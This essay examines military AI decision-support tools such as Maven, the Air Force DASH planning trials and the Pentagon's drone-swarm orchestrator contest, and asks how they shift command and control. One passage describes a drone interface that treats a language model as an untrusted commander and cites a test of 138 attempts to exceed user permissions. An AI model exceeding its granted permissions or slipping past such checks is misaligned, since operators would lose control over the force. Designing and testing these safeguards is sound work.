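# Military AI decision-support and human-machine teaming software, and who controls autonomous swarms

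## Command, control and the meanings of centralisation

The US Department of War's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is a software programme that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, opened it in January 2026 as a prize competition worth up to $100 million. DIU (2026) described the aim as a layer of technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines.

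The Orchestrator is part of a wider group of products that armed forces have begun to adopt. Some are decision-support systems, which sort information and recommend plans to a commander, who formally still makes the decision. Others divide a task between people and partly autonomous machines, which is called human-machine teaming. People who study these tools disagree about their effects. Some expect control over swarms (groups of uncrewed vehicles that adjust their behaviour to one another) to move to fewer and more senior people. Others expect decisions to shift from commanders to the machines. Much of this disagreement arises because "control" and "centralisation" each have several meanings, and a change that centralises a force in one respect can decentralise it in another.

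### Command and control

Command is the authority and responsibility to decide what a force is to do. Control is directing and monitoring how people carry out that decision. Soldiers tend to mention the two together, often as "C2".

A colonel exercises command when she decides that her battalion will hold a bridge until midnight and accept losses to do it. Her operations officer exercises control by following the companies on a map, noticing that one is late to the east bank, and telling another to cover the gap. If the battalion loses the bridge, the colonel is accountable, even if the operations officer made the mistake.

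The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) distinguishes command from control in much the same way. It defines command as the lawful authority that comes with rank or assignment, and this authority belongs to an individual rather than a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates but keep the responsibility. Control is the regulation of forces in line with the commander's intent, and its elements are direction, feedback, information and communication. Software is well suited to control, since so much of it consists of moving and comparing information, but poorly suited to command, if only because a program cannot be held responsible under military law.

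Other armed forces define the terms slightly differently. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, quote Australian doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. The doctrine treats control as a narrower kind of authority that covers part of what a subordinate organisation does. The historian Martin van Creveld (1987), in *Command in War*, uses "command" more loosely to cover all of these activities, much as companies use "management". Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, quote him on this and then adopt the Pentagon's definition of "command and control" as a single activity. So a writer who claims that AI centralises "control" may mean either the colonel's job or the operations officer's.

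### Why armies have layers

Most armies build each unit out of three to five smaller ones. A few squads make a platoon, a few platoons make a company, and so on up to the division and beyond. The usual explanation is that a commander's attention is limited. The span of control is the number of subordinates or units that one commander directs, and a small span requires an army to have many layers.

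If each leader directly commands four people (a span of control of four), a force of 1,024 soldiers needs five levels of leaders and 341 leaders in total (256 + 64 + 16 + 4 + 1). With a span of 32, the same force needs two levels and 33 leaders. In general, a force of N soldiers with a span of s needs about log N / log s levels. Real armies are messier than this, but the calculation shows why anything that widens the span threatens the middle of the hierarchy first.

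*Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon* (Ford, Mullen and Christ, 1998), written for the US Army Research Institute, traces the limit on how many subordinates one person should supervise to research from the 1950s. The psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in attention, plus or minus two, and studies of small groups found that groups of five rated highest for cohesion. Management consultants guessed that both results reflected one basic limit on the mind and advised managers to supervise no more than five subordinates. This reasoning is shaky, because how well five people get along doesn't show how many people a manager can supervise.

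Ford and colleagues regarded the "rule of five" as outdated. Research from the late 1970s onwards had indicated that people can exceed the limit when the work is standardised, the tasks are similar and the organisation makes communication clear. They still expected a commander's workload to rise with the number of subordinate units, but they treated the organisation's structure, which includes that number, as one of seven factors. The others were the nature of the tasks, the complexity of the environment, how long the unit had worked together, technology, the people, and dealings with outside organisations. They thought better equipment for monitoring subordinates should widen the span of control.

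Their evidence came from interviews with 55 officers, who commented on these factors and rated how much harder or easier each one made command and control. Such ratings can show what commanders find burdensome, but not how many units it takes before a commander starts to fail. Forty identical drones running one program are much closer to "standardised" and "similar" than four infantry companies are, which is a reason to expect one person to manage more of them. A mixed fleet, which the Orchestrator is meant to control, loses some of that advantage unless the software can hide the differences.

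### What mission command asks

Layers of command relieve a commander only if the people in them are allowed to make decisions. Under the doctrine of mission command, the superior states the purpose and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. The doctrine descends from the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena, and from the German idea of *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and NATO all endorse some version of it, though Hepworth and colleagues cite research that found considerable differences in how Western forces practise it.

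In the U.S. Army's version of mission command, the superior must explain the operation's purpose, provide the resources, say which decisions she keeps for herself, and accept that subordinates will take risks and sometimes make mistakes. The subordinate must be competent enough to trust and must understand the purpose as the commander two levels up sees it. If his orders no longer make sense or he loses radio contact, he is supposed to act on that purpose without waiting. When he can, he reports what he intends to do and then does it unless his commander forbids it.

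The argument for delegating decisions in battle is that no one person knows enough to make all the important ones, or could keep up with the number of them, and that the subordinate on the spot often sees more. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought the benefit of constant personal intervention "largely illusory", because a commander who intervenes takes over other people's work, ruins their effectiveness, and takes on so many tasks that he cannot finish his own.

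Armies that believe in mission command still tighten control when many units have to move in step, so the right amount of delegation can change within one campaign, as it did during the German advance on France in May 1940. Huge columns had to pass through the Ardennes forest on a strict timetable, and some commanders who disliked their assigned routes ignored the march plan. On the second morning, General von Kleist blamed independent decisions by lower-level leaders for most of the trouble on the roads, and threatened offenders with death if things got worse. A few days later, at the river Meuse, the same army expected those leaders to use their initiative continuously.

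### Four things that can be centralised

Hepworth and colleagues describe a centralised force as one in which authorities and permissions are concentrated in a few people or a single person. This is the ordinary meaning, and it concerns who has the right to decide. But people also call a force centralised when its information flows to one place, when one person or program assigns the tasks, or when every unit depends on the same software. These four features often occur together, which is probably why people use one word for all of them, but they don't have to.

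Suppose a brigade sends 40 drones to find the crew of a helicopter that has come down in the mountains. Four lieutenants launch ten each, from four valleys. The brigade commander has told them to find the crew before dark and to stay on this side of the border, and has left the other decisions to them. Each lieutenant may move the search, recall her drones or end the search in her valley, so authority is dispersed. But information is centralised, because brigade headquarters sees the feeds from all 40 cameras, while each lieutenant sees only those from her own ten drones.

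The drones in each valley exchange positions and divide the search area among themselves, which decentralises tasking beyond the lieutenants to the machines. But the force's technical dependence is almost completely centralised, because all 40 drones run one company's software, with the same map and the same model of what an injured person looks like from above.

If the link to headquarters fails, headquarters loses its feeds but the search continues. If the company sends out a faulty update, detection fails in all four valleys at once, however much authority the lieutenants have. Even when everything works, the brigade commander might notice a bright shape in one of the feeds and ring the lieutenant to suggest a look. The lieutenant's formal authority hasn't changed, but few lieutenants ignore a brigade commander who can see their screen. Centralising information has thus centralised some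 authority, without any change in orders.

Control can also pass to fewer people without passing to more senior ones. If one sergeant with an orchestrator replaces the four lieutenants, tasking goes through fewer people, but at a more junior rank. The public descriptions of the American programme could fit either a general or a sergeant. DIU wrote in January of translating a "battlefield commander's intent", whereas the November announcement, as Newsroom America relayed it, centres on "the operator" and mentions wider options for commanders as a benefit. Either way, if the programme succeeds, many kinds of vehicle will depend on a shared layer of software.

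### From the telegraph to the long screwdriver

People suspected long before AI that better communications shift authority up the chain of command. The electric telegraph gave governments their first real chance to interfere in a distant war from day to day. During the Crimean War of the 1850s, the British and French governments wired instructions to their generals outside Sevastopol, who did not always welcome them. But the telegraph line ended at headquarters and did not reach companies in an attack, so it increased governments' control over generals much more than generals' control over captains.

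American field regulations of 1905, which the U.S. Army reprints as an ancestor of its present doctrine, required officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change meanwhile. Officers were also to avoid them when the sender could not completely foresee the circumstances. These are separate reasons for delegating, because faster communications remove the delay but do much less about unforeseen circumstances.

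Radio then let armies communicate without wires. Simonetti and Tripodi describe how the German army between the world wars adopted it to spread orders and share information, while its doctrine pushed decisions down to junior leaders. The French army of 1940 also counted on excellent communications, but it gave control to senior commanders, who were to run a carefully timed "methodical battle". This contrast counts against any simple law that good communications centralise authority, though they may still make centralising easier for an army already inclined that way.

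In Vietnam, helicopters gave American commanders an aerial view in addition to radio contact. A battalion commander could circle above one of his companies in a firefight and direct it from the air, and his own superiors sometimes circled above him. The company's captain might take instructions from several levels of command at once, even though trees obstructed those officers' view of the fighting.

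Satellites, remote sensors and broadband have since made the helicopter unnecessary. British officers use the term "long screwdriver" for a distant superior's interference in small details at the bottom of the chain of command. The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, calls it a perennial grievance among tactical commanders. He attributes it partly to technology, which lets senior officers, lawyers and politicians watch small actions from afar. They also want to watch, he argues, because in small wars, with a public that they believe dislikes risk, a minor incident can become a political one. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that a commander who can talk to almost every unit will stop acting as a coach and start acting as a chess player. They argue that if everyone from the squad to the theatre headquarters sees the same picture, senior commanders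 may want to direct the units' movements themselves.

The U.S. Army also warns that equipment for monitoring lower levels of command increases the temptation to control them directly, and that a commander who does so risks losing sight of the larger battle. Its remedy is understanding and discipline, which seems a weak safeguard when a general can watch units on a live feed and phone them.

Payne himself doubts that senior commanders micromanage as often as people complain. They may have the means, but their attention is limited, which is also why armies developed layers of command. He suspects that subordinates often police themselves, passing over the best approach for fear that somebody is watching. If he is right, centralised information can change what a lieutenant does even when no senior officer is watching.

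His doubt also depends on commanders' attention staying scarce. Distance and slow messages used to protect a subordinate's freedom to decide, but they offer little protection in well-connected forces. The remaining protection is that a general cannot watch 40 feeds at once. Software that monitored them and passed on only the one that mattered would remove most of that protection too.

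## What decision-support software does before an order is given

Software that monitors many feeds and passes on only what seems important is already in wide use. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, a data-analysis company, developed for the Pentagon.

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules as elaborate decision trees. Modern ones combine several kinds of model, which fail in different ways. For that reason, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who debate military "AI" should say exactly which system they mean. Following one piece of information through the software shows the differences most clearly. Suppose a headquarters badly wants to find a truck that carries a rocket launcher, and a satellite photographs the truck at the edge of a wood.

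### Collecting and merging

In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

The sources also came in different formats, so analysts switched between separate systems, sometimes with paper printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven (the Pentagon initiative that produced the system), recalled that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those percentages are his impression, not a measurement, but the imbalance he described explains why merging data came first.

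Merging software converts reports to a common format and puts them all on one map. In 2024, the version of Maven used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Much of this work is ordinary programming, but it is harder to determine whether a truck in a photograph is the same vehicle that a radar picked up an hour earlier. Programs usually decide this statistically, from position, time and speed. When they get it wrong, the map shows one truck as two, or two trucks as one.

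The analyst now has a single picture but no longer sees how it was put together. Unless the designers show the difference, a truck that three sensors detected a minute ago looks the same as a truck that one sensor detected yesterday. The picture can also vary by user. Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that Maven can restrict data and change the screen according to a user's role or security clearance. A lieutenant may therefore see only part of the shared map.

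### Detecting and classifying

The photograph then goes to an image classifier, a program trained on many labelled pictures to pick out similar objects in new ones. It typically scores each object on how closely it resembles, say, a launcher, and the software marks the objects that score above some threshold. In Maven, a yellow box appears around the object, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The analyst mostly doesn't see pictures without boxes, because the software is meant to save her from reviewing them. Other models search text for useful signals in a similar way.

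How much an analyst should trust a yellow box that flags a vehicle as a launcher depends on how rare launchers are. Suppose the software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and correctly classifies 95 percent of the launchers and 95 percent of the other vehicles. It flags 95 launchers and misses five, but it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. The analyst receives 590 flags, of which only 95, about 16 percent, are launchers.

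In general, let p be the share of launchers among the vehicles, s the share of launchers that the software flags, and f the share of other vehicles that it flags by mistake. The share of correct flags is then ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). If half of the vehicles were launchers, 95 percent of the same software's flags would be correct. If the army destroyed 50 of the 100 launchers and nothing else changed, the share would drop from 16 percent to about 9. The software's flags would become less reliable as the army destroyed more launchers, even though its advertised accuracy stayed at 95 percent.

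Developers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the software then usually misses more launchers. Adding a second sensor helps more. If it is equally accurate, and the software flags a vehicle only when both sensors agree, about 90 launchers and 25 other vehicles remain, so 78 percent of the flags are right. This is a good argument for merging data, but it assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, and a convincing decoy might fool both.

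Human review also helps, but at 30 seconds a flag, one analyst needs almost five hours to check 590 flags. She can throw out false alarms, but to find the five missed launchers she would have to go back to the unmarked pictures. None of this accounts for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The 95 percent figure would change in the field. Soldiers told Probasco that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed. They noticed, and the developers working alongside them improved it. A unit without developers on hand might have to wait for a fix.

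### Ranking and planning

If the analyst confirms the truck, the software adds it to a list of confirmed objects and ranks them. It may use a simple formula that weighs how dangerous each object is against how soon it may move, or a model that has learned priorities from earlier choices. Somebody chose the formula's weights or the model's examples. A commander who sees the truck in fourth place probably doesn't see that a small change in the weights would have put it first. Whoever sets the weights for a whole force therefore has a form of control that organisation charts don't show, because they direct much of the force's attention.

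The software can then propose what to do. Maven's recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike a target, and users can compare them by time, distance and fuel. More ambitious tools produce whole courses of action, meaning candidate plans for a commander. Developers have three main kinds of model for this:

- An optimiser searches through combinations of units, routes and timings for the one that scores best within set limits. If nobody told it about the fog, its best plan may be useless.
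- A simulation plays a plan forward, often many times with different luck, and reports how it tends to turn out. The results depend on what its designers assumed about the enemy.
- A language model drafts plans from written instructions and answers questions about them. It can also write a fluent justification for a bad plan.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in an interview that CSIS cites that, besides drafting, language models could help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. Analysts can check a pattern against the detections, but they have no similar way to check an interpretation of intent.

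The commander sees a few options and a table of numbers, but not the plans the software discarded or the considerations nobody entered. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, warns against relying too heavily on what can be counted, and recalls the "body count" that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam.

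### Passing the choice to a unit

The last step needs little AI. Workflow software sends the request to whoever has the authority to approve it, then to the unit that will act, and then to analysts who assess the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

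Moving detections by hand was slow, and Probasco describes the process as inefficient and error-prone. But each person who retyped the entry also had a chance to look at the truck, and one of them might have noticed that the supposed rocket launcher had a dairy's name on its side. Nobody designed those transfers as safety checks, and they may not have caught many mistakes. Still, an army that removes them should know that it is also removing some chances to catch a mistake.

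### Maven in late 2026

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to label drone video. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Mazol attributed part of the growth to the war with Iran.

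Until October 2026, the Marine Corps licence for Maven covered only certain commands on one secret network. A new agreement lets every command, including the reserves, use the system on any applicable network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 5,500 Marines used it in the month before an August training summit.

NATO allies also use Maven, and some took part in one of its development exercises in 2023. Limits on what each user could see made this easier, because the Americans could share a common picture without sharing all the information behind it.

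Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Stanley (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). He says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

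This growth clearly centralises information and technical dependence. Its effect on decision rights is less obvious, because a licence for every Marine command also gives junior staffs tools that only higher headquarters used to have.

Maven has so far depended on one company, Anthropic, for its language models. Anthropic's Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily switch. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have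 since agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would work inside Maven.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it lets about 20 people do work that once took more than 2,000. It comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reported in 2024 that the corps's cell had matched the performance of the 2,000-person cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history.

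Probasco interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and attended one development exercise in June 2023. She left out details of how the system works because the army was using it, so readers can't tell whether "matched" refers to speed, the number of targets, accuracy or all of these. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it is citing Probasco's study, so this isn't a second finding.

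The exercises started with simulations and ended with units firing at practice targets, which are easier to find than people who are hiding. The two headcounts also may not cover the same work. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build Maven, and the Scarlet Dragon count of 20 doesn't include their engineers. The Iraq figure may include support staff whose counterparts in Scarlet Dragon worked elsewhere.

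The hundredfold reduction in staff comes from one cell in an exercise and doesn't measure the labour a war takes. The true reduction could be much smaller and still matter a great deal. If a fair count found that the work took 200 people, that would still be nine-tenths fewer than the old cell had.

Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

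### What officials say about the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran is Maven's largest known use. Stanley said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site that confirmed the document was authentic. In September he said that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, which it says is ten times what was possible before Maven.

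These numbers are consistent. If about 1,000 strikes came on the first day, another 1,000 came over the next three, or about 330 a day, which is close to the 38-day average of about 340. But this consistency is weak evidence that the numbers are accurate if they all came from the same department.

Maven's contribution is harder to determine. Terrill reports that officials say they used it to identify and bomb the targets, whereas CSIS writes that it helped to strike them. Former commanders told Task & Purpose that AI mattered mainly because it sped up the analysis of when and where to strike. The total number of targets struck doesn't show how many the software found, how many planners had listed before the war, how many were mistakes, or how many the Americans would have hit anyway.

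*AI in military decision support systems* (2025) reviews Maven and tools that Ukraine and Israel have reportedly used (the best-known Israeli ones are Gospel and Lavender). It describes greater speed and scale as the software's main attraction, but also as a source of risk in how people work with it.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has compared planning software with people in two-week trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each trial, software developers build tools alongside the military crews who will try them. The first took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed afterwards that the software had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

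For DASH-2, that summer, six companies and one military team built tools to match weapons to targets. They watched crews work unaided, then wrote and tested their software. The tools produced answers in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, so an officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to a single problem. Other software would have to shorten the list, and a commander would depend even more on how that software ranked the solutions.

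Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more guarded. He said that not all of the software's plans would have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Claude said people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. That makes the software about 400 times faster per plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports the same trial as ten seconds against 16 minutes for a single plan, or about 100 times faster. At either speed, the bottleneck soon becomes checking the plans rather than producing them.

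During DASH-3 in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain faced problems that spanned air, sea, space and electronic warfare. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force article, reported that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable, while the software took less than a minute and 97 percent of the best tool's were viable.

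The experiment compared the best of several tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further caveats in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. Most of the crews knew air operations best, and they had to work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material. The company with the winning tool cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its software could use them, but nobody did the equivalent for the crews.

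A trial that vendors support in this way can show that software can do a task, how quickly it does it, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and whether operators like the result. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, was sceptical at first but later called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

But the trial can't show how an average tool would perform with messy, classified data and no developers in the room. Staff had to add weather effects to the simulation by hand, which matters because weather had caused trouble in DASH-2. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

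The Air Force ran another DASH experiment in 2026, with a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. The published results concern workload and procurement more than the quality of plans (Edwards, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, 2026). Competing companies' tools ran inside government-owned test software, an arrangement officials want so that no single vendor can lock them in. If it reaches the field, it would reduce dependence on any one vendor, though every tool would still rely on the government's shared software layer.

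### When such software suits the task

A later CSET study, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), suggests that commanders ask about a system's scope, its data, and how people and software work together.

The scope should be well defined, and conditions in the field should resemble those in the training data. Predictions from physical laws, such as how long an aircraft takes to reach the wood, are much safer than predictions of what people will do. CSET points out that good models and direct observations of human behavior are lacking, and that some uncertainty will remain however much data an army collects. Finding the launcher in a photograph can therefore be a suitable task, but guessing where its crew will drive next is much less suitable, even though a single product may offer both on the same screen.

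The data have to support the conclusion. Armies have little data about war, and what they have is skewed by where their sensors are and by enemies who try to deceive them. CSET thinks traditional intelligence work can be more valuable in such cases, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the context.

The people and the software need to be judged as one system. Language models can produce confident-sounding errors and false reasons for them, and users under stress may accept or seek out answers that suit them. Organisations may also hurry a decision or give it too few staff if a tool seems easy to use.

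CSET mostly recommends organisational remedies. It says commanders should set out when and where their forces may use a system. Operators should train on it, and those involved in lethal operations should pass exams. Units should renew their certification regularly, and each should have an officer who records errors and reports them up the chain of command.

Maven's growth makes several of these conditions harder to meet. The platform has no single scope because it handles targeting, logistics and budgets, and its user base doubled in eight months, which creates a need for a lot of training. The Marine Corps encourages its commands to appoint someone to lead Maven's implementation, but Terrill mentions no duty to record errors.

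Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on weapon autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. By their reading, the directive would apply to an autonomous drone that selected a truck as its target, but not to software that ranked the truck fourth on a commander's list.

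## How one operator directs many machines

Decision-support software recommends an action, but a person still has to order a unit to carry it out. An orchestrator sends out the tasks itself and reports the results, so the operator deals with one program instead of 40 machines.

### What "teaming" adds to "tool"

This is a form of human-machine teaming, which differs from using a tool because the people and machines adjust to each other. A searchlight stays pointed where a soldier aimed it, even if he falls asleep. A search drone with a low battery can fly home while another takes over its area, and an operator who sees this on her screen can narrow the search in response.

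To work with a drone, a soldier has to learn its controls, as he would with a searchlight, but he also has to predict when it will turn back, what it will do if the radio link fails, and which decisions it will leave to him. Its designers have to give the software a usable record of what he wants. Otherwise, the drone can adjust to its battery level but not to his goals.

One objection to the word "teaming" is that it credits the machine with qualities it lacks. Members of a human team share a purpose, and they can refuse an order or take the blame for a mistake. A drone that takes over its neighbour's search area doesn't share the purpose of finding the missing people. The word could also do harm. When a corporal says he has searched the north slope, his sergeant can assume he would have mentioned a cave he couldn't see into. But a status line that reads "north slope complete" may mean only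 that the aircraft reached its last coordinate. An operator who thinks of the program as a colleague may read too much into that line, and if the search fails, calling the group a "team" assigns some of the responsibility to a machine that can't bear any.

People also use the term "teaming" loosely. The Air Force put it in the name of its DASH trials, where the software mostly supplied plans to people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) lists five roles in its "human-swarm team", and people fill all five.

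The objection to the word seems right, but machines and people do divide tasks and adjust to each other. How well they do this determines how many machines one person can direct.

### From one sentence to 40 flight paths

Suppose the sergeant with an orchestrator has to use 40 drones to find the helicopter crew in the mountains. She tells it to search all four valleys, start with the northern one, finish before dark and stay on this side of the border. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a sponsor of the American Orchestrator programme, asked for instructions like this, in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Some systems also let the operator draw on a map, which shows a border more exactly than a description does.

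The software then translates the sentence into goals and limits that a computer can check. "Before dark" becomes a clock time, "this side of the border" becomes a line on the map, and "start with the northern one" becomes an order of priority. Her sentence leaves out how close to the border a drone may fly, and whether the drones must have landed by dark or only finished looking. A language model handles varied wording well, but it can also fill in such missing details without flagging that it has done so. Older systems avoid this problem by offering a fixed list of "plays", as in a sports playbook. The operator picks one and modifies it.

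The orchestrator then shows the operator the border line, the deadline and the number of drones, and waits for her to confirm them. A misunderstanding is easiest to correct at this point because no drones have taken off.

Designers can add checks that don't depend on the operator. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, treat the language model as an "untrusted commander". Their server validates every command, asks for confirmation of risky ones, and enforces a geofence, a boundary that the drone may not cross whatever the model requests. They cite a test on small electronic devices in which ordinary checks of a command's format rejected none of 138 attempts to exceed the user's permissions, since a forbidden command can still be correctly formatted.

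Once the sergeant confirms, the orchestrator divides the mission into tasks. Taranta and colleagues describe three layers of software for this from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A tactic such as an "overhead scan" splits an area into regions. A primitive makes one robot do one thing, such as move to a place while avoiding threats. Algorithms process the sensor data and drive the motors.

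Much of the work of dividing an area among drones is simple geometry. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple planner that splits an area into a grid and sends one drone to the middle of each cell. If a cell is w metres wide and l metres long, the camera must cover a circle of radius r = ½√(w² + l²) to include the corners. The drone therefore flies at a height of r / tan(θ/2), where θ is the camera's angle of view.

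If 12 drones divide an area of 400 by 300 metres equally, each can cover a square cell 100 metres on each side. The circle around that cell has a radius of about 71 metres, so a drone whose camera sees 90 degrees must fly about 71 metres up to see the whole cell. If four drones fail, the other eight can cover cells of 100 by 150 metres from about 90 metres up. The map still shows full coverage, but a person on the ground now looks smaller in every picture, and the operator may not notice that the search has got worse.

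During execution, the orchestrator sends short commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point", and the autopilot on each aircraft computes how to carry them out. Many drones accept such commands in a common format, MAVLink. To handle a mixed fleet, Iannoli and colleagues also give every device a machine-readable description of what it can do, so that the planning software can use it regardless of who built it. In some swarms, the vehicles jointly compute part of the plan.

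The vehicles report their position, battery level and findings, and the orchestrator summarizes these reports for the sergeant. It has to distinguish commands a drone has accepted from those it has carried out, so Iannoli and colleagues make the program read the drone's actual state before it counts a step as finished.

Finally, the sergeant may need to correct the plan. If a shepherd reports smoke in the western valley, she gives a new instruction and the software translates it. The software can also make some corrections by itself. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a field test in December 2019 in which operators marked areas of interest on a tablet and small rovers spent more of their time there. Hardware faults reduced the team from four rovers to two, but the remaining two still followed the markings because these didn't depend on the number of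 rovers. A test with four rovers is little evidence of how well this would work with forty.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon wants companies to build this whole chain for its mixed fleet. DIU opened a prize challenge for this with DAWG and the US Navy on 13 January 2026, and expected several winners to share up to $100 million. Companies had until 25 January to enter.

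The contest consists of "sprints" that get harder. DIU selects companies only before the first one, and a company that fails a sprint is out. Those that do well move straight to follow-on contracts. Emil Michael, then DIU's acting director, called this approach "the new standard" for such contests. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, the plan was for five phases over six months, from software development to tests in real conditions.

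DIU's announcement covers "understanding, tasking and coordinating" vehicles and doesn't mention targets. But the Pentagon's description of the later stages includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination", according to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. An interface first used to move boats could therefore end up handling attacks.

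The same report, which relies largely on unnamed sources, gives the best public account of who is taking part. Two of those sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken words into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made no bid of its own and its role would be cursory. Two of its partners had chosen to include its open-source model.

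Bloomberg saw the document for one of these bids. Applied Intuition, a defence contractor, would supply the operator's interface and some of the commands. Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI, a start-up, would provide the orchestration software that controls the drones. But its diagram shows OpenAI's software between the operator and the machines, in a section labelled "Orchestrator". SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working together on the entire project, without OpenAI's limit.

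The limit's effect depends on what counts as translation. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a five-level scale for language models in drones, which runs from parser (the model sorts a sentence into fields) to autopilot. OpenAI's reported role belongs at the bottom. The Pentagon's sample command, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", also fits there because it leaves little to interpret (a USV is an uncrewed boat). The sergeant's instruction requires much more interpretation. If a model interprets "stay on this side of the border" as keeping a margin of 500 metres, it has made part of the plan, even though it would still be labelled a translator in a diagram.

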